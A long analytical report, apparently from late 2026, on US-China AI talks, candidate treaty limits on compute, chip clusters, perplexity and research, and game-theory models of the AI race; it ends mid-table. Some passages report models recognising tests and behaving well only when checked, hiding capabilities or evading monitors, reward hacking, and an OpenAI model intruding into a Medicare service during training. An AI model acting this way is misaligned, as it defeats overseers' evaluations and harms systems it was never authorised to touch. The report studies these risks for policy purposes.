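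Reports that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" go further than the evidence. Trump was describing what he intended to do, and he set no minimum. The White House promoted his Fox News interview from Shenzhen in *ICYMI* (2026), but it does not appear to have issued a fact sheet on the meeting like the one it published in September.

The Chinese account is shorter. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not report that Trump had agreed to this. The table compares the public accounts from September to November.

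| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Next session of the dialogue | By November | In November |
| Agenda | Testing before release, human judgment, incident alerts | Risks and benefits of AI, incident channel |
| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Absent from Xinhua's report; Xi wants AI under human control generally |
| Guardrails | Trump said the two countries would do some jointly | Absent from Xinhua's report |

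Bessent and Trump could still be right despite Beijing's silence. Chinese reports of such meetings concentrate on what Xi said, and keeping humans in charge of military AI would fit his wider demand. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, also repeats Trump's remarks about joint safeguards without disputing them. Still, Beijing could easily deny an agreement that only Washington has described. If a Chinese weapon attacked without human approval, Washington would have no Chinese text to cite in response.

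Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders issued a declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Russia has not joined the AI arrangements between the United States and China. Its absence makes little difference to frontier development but matters for military AI, because China and the United States may be unwilling to limit their weapons if Russia does not.

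### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

It is unclear whether the second session took place. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next session as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result.

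Washington might count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, and the Korea Times guessed in September that this was what the White House meant. But the Taiwanese report gave a separate date, and five days after the Shenzhen meeting Caixin still expected a session, which suggests that officials planned a separate meeting. They could also have postponed it. According to United Daily News, officials at the first session agreed only to meet again in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would keep that promise but miss the date in the White House's fact sheet.

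A short delay would not matter much. It would be more worrying if the officials met and still could not define an incident, because the channel cannot work until they do.

### Why none of this limits speed

The Bletchley Declaration and the Lima agreement are only shared statements. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would be one too, if China confirms it. The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. The dialogue has taken place at least once, but there is no public sign that the channel is in use. Neither the United States nor China has publicly promised the other to hold back a model or a training run.

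The dialogue could lead to firmer terms on how AI is developed. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's exchange of testing methods might be a start, because governments that already use similar tests would find it easier to require them in a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. He considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

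Neither government's published agenda includes the speed of AI development. Both want to stay competitive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Trump said "whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference where he promised joint guardrails. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. An agreement of that kind could include incident alerts and perhaps safety tests, but it would exclude any limit that let China catch up.

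The two countries have taken some of the first steps in a different order from the hypothetical path that Scher and colleagues describe. That path starts with tracking AI hardware, but the countries have begun work on a communication channel first. This makes sense for rivals because a channel is cheaper and reveals less. But it gives neither side any practice in counting the other's chips, which a later limit on training compute would probably depend on.

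### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi have another opportunity on 14 and 15 December, when the G20 meets in Doral, near Miami. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to the Russian state media report *Трамп: председатель КНР Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в США* (Vesti, 5 December). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* (Dnews) reports that Trump does not expect Putin, and Russia plans to send its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov.

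Neither report names AI as a topic. A wider agreement among the G20 also looks unlikely, because the US had cut back the summit's agenda months earlier. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the summit would serve mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The two will probably have to spend much of their time on trade, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027.

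The United States and China could still make progress on AI without negotiating anything new. They could publish a joint text on the guardrails, which would show whether Xi accepts Trump's description of them, and a short notice naming the offices at each end of the incident channel, which would show that the channel exists. If they do neither, Britain will have a chance to put AI on the agenda when it takes over the G20 presidency, though it cannot commit either country to anything.

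## What could a treaty limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which seismologists could estimate from abroad. AI has no comparable unit of danger. Negotiators would have to regulate something associated with danger, such as the amount of computation used in training, the number of chips in a building, a model's test score, a safety procedure or a type of research. The quantities that are easiest to count are mostly poor guides to what a model can do.

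### Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, because for each fragment of text the model learns from, training takes roughly six operations per internal number the model uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion numbers at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate 3 × 10²⁴.

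An inspector would start from the hardware. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on 16-bit numbers, some 40% of its maximum. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is about a month on a thousand chips or five years on 16.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues' own calculation assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, so 16 chips finish the same run in two years. Their draft treaty counts each operation as at least one FLOP in any number format, so a developer could not lower the official total by using less precise numbers.

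They would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled for compute and proposed these limits:

| Training | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
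| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and training it again would be illegal. Earlier treaties have also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

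In the middle band, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes 100 chips about a month, so an American university with a modest cluster could need a Chinese inspector's signature. The draft allows military and intelligence sites to have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic checks.

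Older models have a separate rule because developers cannot recall a model people have already downloaded. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them freely available. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could forbid training them further on a large scale.

Limits on training also don't restrict how existing models are used. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. That assumption now looks out of date. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. If a treaty stopped new training, those models could still be used to look for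 better training methods. Preventing this would require monitoring how companies use their models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive than limiting training.

### The number of chips in one place

Counting chips shows what someone could train, even if they aren't training anything now. The draft applies to any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that threshold. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together or if a fast enough connection links them.

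Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Each government would update its list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many the world produces each year.

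Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though it would be much simpler and new chips will soon outnumber old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, however small their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

One proposal is for governments to phase in a register of computing sites by size. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be on it within ten days, and sites with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give a cheating government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

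The phased register would be one part of the draft's path from confidence-building measures to binding limits. Conditions for lifting those limits might include several years of demonstrated success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and a single, internationally monitored project to develop more advanced AI.

A developer could get around a limit on cluster size by spreading one training run over many sites. About a thousand chips could finish a forbidden run in a month, and 63 clusters of 16 chips would contain that many. Connecting them would break the draft's rules, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a ban on large runs to push cheats towards this method, with several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips acting as one. Governments might therefore have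 to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 4 × 10²² in three years. In a little over four years it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to report it. The five-year run on 16 chips would take 67 days in three years' time.

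Progress can also come in sudden jumps rather than at the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Governments would have time to lower the limit if progress were steady, but a jump this large could make it obsolete before they noticed.

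Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss some very capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

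backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this is bad news for most treaty proposals based on compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more. The disclosure is less of a problem for the draft treaty, whose limit is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But the disclosure suggests that a limit high enough not to disrupt today's companies would do little to slow them down.

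Governments could keep lowering the limit. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each lower limit would apply to more people. If progress continued at this rate, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

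### Limits on capability

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting capability directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman want limits even for AI that behaves as intended, because people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding.

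OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI addressed its proposal to other developers, but governments could adopt the same kind of limit if they agreed on how to measure it.

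OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

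Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call loss. In the example it is about 1.39. OpenAI gives losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of roughly 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

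He proposes that developers agree to stop at a certain level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they reach a specific safety milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Perplexity has two advantages over ordinary tests. Developers can measure it as it falls during training and stop at a limit, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only after training. It also stays useful for longer. On MMLU, once the standard exam for language models, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that scores cannot legitimately go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A treaty that based its limit on such a test would soon need a new test.

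Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions, to teach it to write code and solve problems. This can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity.

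Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these results:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
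| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

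Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, and that different companies' figures are hard to compare because they train and test on different text. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much to rely on perplexity. Kaplan thinks limiting pretraining alone could make matters worse by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* explains that badly designed rewards can teach a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

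Kaplan also argues that perplexity is easy to game. Companies normally want low perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but a company might find subtler ones, such as training the model on material that makes it worse at predicting the test text.

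Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, since auditors would probably notice blatant cheating and could improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep inventing better training methods without using them. Capability could then jump as soon as someone lifted or broke the limit, and a rival could steal the methods in the meantime. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) finds the same concern in Anthropic's reply.

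Kaplan suggests measuring three things instead of setting a single limit: what fully trained models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. A capability index could also help governments adjust a compute limit, because Epoch AI uses its index to estimate how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better software.

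Limits based on tests of what a model can do would reflect danger better, but they would be harder to put in a treaty between rivals. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot measure a model's perplexity or its skill at evading monitors. Beijing and Washington would each need access to the other country's unreleased models. Both would also have to be sure that they were testing the right model and that its developer had not trained it to hide what it could do.

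### Safety conditions

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A treaty could require something similar, or simply require models to pass certain tests before release. Either requirement would limit dangerous models without slowing every developer equally. It is also easy to record whether a company ran a test.

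A pass is much harder to interpret. Developers can't test a model in every situation it might meet, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that more capable models are better at recognising tests. Such models might behave well only when they think someone is checking, but OpenAI's results were more mixed. Models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and models that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests seem useful, but they fall well short of proving that a model will behave well once released.

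Anthropic has a similar difficulty interpreting its own results. In its recent automated tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 had a score of 2.67, IT之家 reports. This could mean larger models are safer, but Kaplan cautions that they are also more aware of being tested. If a treaty let developers proceed once a model scored below some number, a model could pass because it recognized the test.

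A rule about testing before release would not have prevented the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare service, because it happened during internal training and evaluation. To cover such incidents, a treaty would have to require safeguards before a company starts training a model or lets it act on the company's own systems.

Scher and Thiergart consider safety conditions close to the ideal form of agreement. Under these conditions, governments would approve a documented argument that a system is safe. They used compute limits in their analysis because researchers did not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such an argument should contain. Two years later, the leading companies still disagree about what to measure.

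### Kinds of research

A ban on certain research could keep better algorithms from weakening the other limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to spread training across many sites. It would also restrict work on designing and making more efficient AI chips, since these use less electricity and are easier to hide. Specific applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling would remain legal. A technical body would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden work elsewhere.

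Research has no natural unit that a treaty could limit. Governments could count the people able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands, but the count wouldn't show what they are working on, and it would omit AI systems, which already do some of this work. Limits on compute could also miss important research, because a promising idea may need very little compute until someone tries it on a large scale, and the most dangerous idea might come from a different approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

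A treaty could instead limit the share of computing power that companies spend on improving AI. In one example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), this share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of companies' computing power goes to serving customers. Companies would log each job's purpose and how many chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen think that the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which is accurate enough to detect a return from 20% to 66% but not a small breach.

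Someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capability research. A company could present capability research as safety work or product development, and some projects fit more than one category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but the company would then have less reason to move its chips to safety research. American and Chinese officials would probably argue often about these categories, especially over their own companies' work.

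### Terms for a first agreement

Exchanging information would suit a first agreement best. Governments could report which safety tests their developers use, when they have found a dangerous ability, and what they did about it. Neither side could be sure that the other's reports were complete, but a government would not gain much just by leaving something out.

They could also declare their largest data centres and give notice of large training runs. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, because counting chips and installing cameras needs no new technology. Anthropic's suggested threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might be a reasonable place to start. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips about a month, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres that small. A notice requirement would let both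 governments practise counting before they depended on it, without slowing anyone down.

Actual limits are harder to enforce. At declared sites, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing without learning military or commercial secrets. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of development. A perplexity limit would also need a shared test and auditors with access to unreleased models. A research ban would need a way to detect forbidden work that may leave little physical trace.

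The draft's ban on training runs starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would require the most searching for hidden clusters. A hundred chips could complete a run of that size in under ten months, and clusters smaller than that may be very difficult to find. A government that accepted the ban today would rely on informants and its own spies to learn whether the other side was complying.

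## When would it be in both rivals' interest to slow down?

A government might keep to an agreement even if it wasn't sure its rival was doing the same. Its choice would depend on how dangerous it thought advanced AI was, how much it expected to gain by developing it first, and how likely it thought its rival was to hold back. Researchers study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

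### Two versions of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a normal pace or speeds up by putting less effort into managing risks. One country gets there first. Each has an even chance if they choose the same pace, but if only one speeds up, it is more likely to win. When either speeds up, both face more danger, because an AI that escaped control or helped terrorists could harm both.

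The model uses symbols, but invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that coming first is worth 12, coming second is worth 2, and a country that speeds up alone has a 90% chance of winning. If both hold back, each can expect the average of 12 and 2, which is 7. If one speeds up alone, it can expect 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 = 11 and the other can expect 3, and both then subtract the cost of the danger. If that cost is 2, the payoffs are these, with the American one first in each pair:

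| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 7, 7 | 1, 9 |
| United States speeds up | 9, 1 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by speeding up. It gets 9 instead of 7 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 1 if China doesn't. China can reason the same way, so both speed up and get 5 each, although they would have got 7 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

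Now suppose that the danger costs each country 6:

| | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 7, 7 | −3, 5 |
| United States speeds up | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

Speeding up alone now brings only 5, so each country prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. If it expects the other to speed up, it still prefers 1 to −3 and speeds up as well. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

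Mutual restraint becomes stable when the danger is greater than what a country gains by speeding up alone. That gain is 4 in this example, because speeding up raises the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and first place is worth 12 while second is worth 2. A smaller prize therefore has the same effect as a greater danger. If first place were worth only 6, the gain would be 1.6, and a danger of 2 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

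A stag hunt still requires some trust, though less as the danger grows. With the numbers in the second table, holding back is the better choice if a government thinks its rival is at least 67% likely to do the same. If the danger were counted as a loss of 10, 40% would be enough.

### What evidence of danger changes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, expresses the same threshold as a probability. If someone thinks losing control of superintelligence would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, they should prefer mutual restraint to building it alone when the chance of losing control is above 10%. If the loss would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. One reader replied that a leader might value winning much more than this, since superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

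Evidence of danger can therefore make restraint worthwhile even if the two governments trust each other no more than before. But it has to convince both of them. If the United States believed the second table and China believed the first, China would speed up whatever the United States did, and the United States would expect this and speed up too.

Some evidence could also make the race worse. If an AI broke into a military network, governments would learn that such systems are valuable as well as dangerous. Suppose governments then put the harm from the danger at 6 instead of 2, and the value of first place at 22 instead of 12. A country would then gain 8 by speeding up alone, and the race would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

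Researchers disagree about whether a large enough danger would end the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would increase the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. They think states that put survival first should cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead concludes that rivals who fear coming second will race however large the catastrophe. In the tables, this could happen once a country is certain that its rival will speed up. It then faces the danger whatever it does, so even a loss of 600 would not stop it from racing.

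That depends on one reckless country being as dangerous as two. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the risk depends on who wins. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to work on safety can still win, and does so safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these results:

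| How bad a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe win would be | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses even if the other races |

These figures depend heavily on guesses such as the 15%, and the model treats each government as a single rational player that chooses only once. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. Still, the model shows that a purely selfish government could have reason to pause.

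### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

The best-known model of the race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

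A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers calculated how much safety the teams would choose depending on what they knew. If the maximum capability is 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
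|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting safety would improve their chances too little to justify the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the next team is close behind. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can take full precautions.

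Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. Their model makes strong assumptions: some team always wins, all teams choose once and at the same time, and none can pause, sign an agreement or punish a cheat. It also assumes that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than a rival's success. That would not be true of a government that feared extinction more than foreign domination.

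Knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other over time, and suggests that the results may also apply to the United States and China. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, and the risk is high enough, one can stop first and count on the other to follow. If detection is too slow, racing until disaster strikes can become stable. Faster detection can also do harm when trust is moderate, by tempting each company to wait for the other to stop first.

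Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, since one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A treaty might therefore work best if inspectors confirmed that each country was within the limits without revealing how good its models were. This would be easier if the treaty limited training compute rather than capability, because a capability limit would require each side to see the other's test results.

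### Why arms control is rare

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that one reason is the risk of letting inspectors in. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat in secret, but they find this incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections.

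Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Researchers have found three periods in which fear of what inspections would reveal hindered arms control. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers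 did limit their largest warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Three periods can't establish how often secrecy prevents agreement, but the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries.

The conflict is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place near other secrets. Inspectors would need to visit a few large plants to enforce a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, but they might have to visit many military bases to enforce a ban on turning that material into bombs. For AI, the equivalent of the large plant is the data centre, where inspectors could count chips without learning much about what the chips were running. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of training or research, they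 would probably have to examine the software.

Software inspections could expose three kinds of secret. The first is a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. A spy who copied them would have the model without the cost of training it. The second is the developer's algorithms, which could help a rival train better models on the same chips. The third is how the armed forces use a model, which could reveal where those forces are vulnerable.

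In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They point out that inspectors at a nuclear power plant learned little about a country's conventional forces, whereas civilian and military AI can be almost identical. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware. This could help governments agree on AI weapons, but it wouldn't slow frontier AI development.

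Vaynman and Volpe may be too pessimistic about limits on hardware. Checking those limits requires less access than checking limits on software, and engineers are working on ways to check a data centre without seeing its secrets. China would probably find inspections harder to accept than the United States would. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state, which hides more about its economy, its armed forces and dissent within the government. But inspections are also risky for the United States, because its developers have better models to steal.

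### The argument that no treaty is possible

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an AI safety treaty fanciful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him alongside Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in case of attack, but a country that held back from superintelligence would have nothing to retaliate with. Their case, together with the common worry about secret cheating, comes to this:

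1. Each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does.
2. Neither side can see the other cheating.
3. Even a small lead is decisive.
4. Therefore neither side will sign.

In the stag hunt, a country does better by holding back when its rival does, because cheating would get it 5 instead of 7. Restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the countries choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues consider a rule under which both countries race permanently once either has cheated. A country that cheats then gains an advantage worth 4 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it sets off a race whose danger lowers its payoff by 2. If profits before AGI are the same at either pace, holding back is better as long as AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving before the response. The threat of a race would therefore deter cheating better now than when AGI is about to arrive.

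Large-scale cheating would also be hard to hide completely, because it requires thousands of chips and many people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check on a rival, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them, interviews with staff and espionage. Many of the technical methods have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. They cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so they would not catch someone developing a better algorithm on a small cluster.

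A small lead might not be decisive between nuclear powers. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems offline. China could therefore still deter an invasion if it fell behind the United States in AI. But a leading country might gain an enormous economic advantage without invading anyone. Karl Mueller also points out in his chapter that governments act on what they believe about AGI, so a mistaken belief that a small lead was decisive could still drive a race.

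Even if all three premises were true of a halt to frontier development, rivals could still agree on safety tests and incident reports, where cheating would gain them little. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the case for racing also assumes that another country is racing or soon will be. A treaty with working inspections could make that assumption false. The argument is most convincing against a broad limit on the pace of AI progress, where cheating would gain a country the most.

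### Losing a lead or having it frozen

The payoff tables treat the two countries as equals, but American models are about seven months ahead by the estimate Finke uses. What happens to that lead would depend on the terms:

| Terms | Effect on a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
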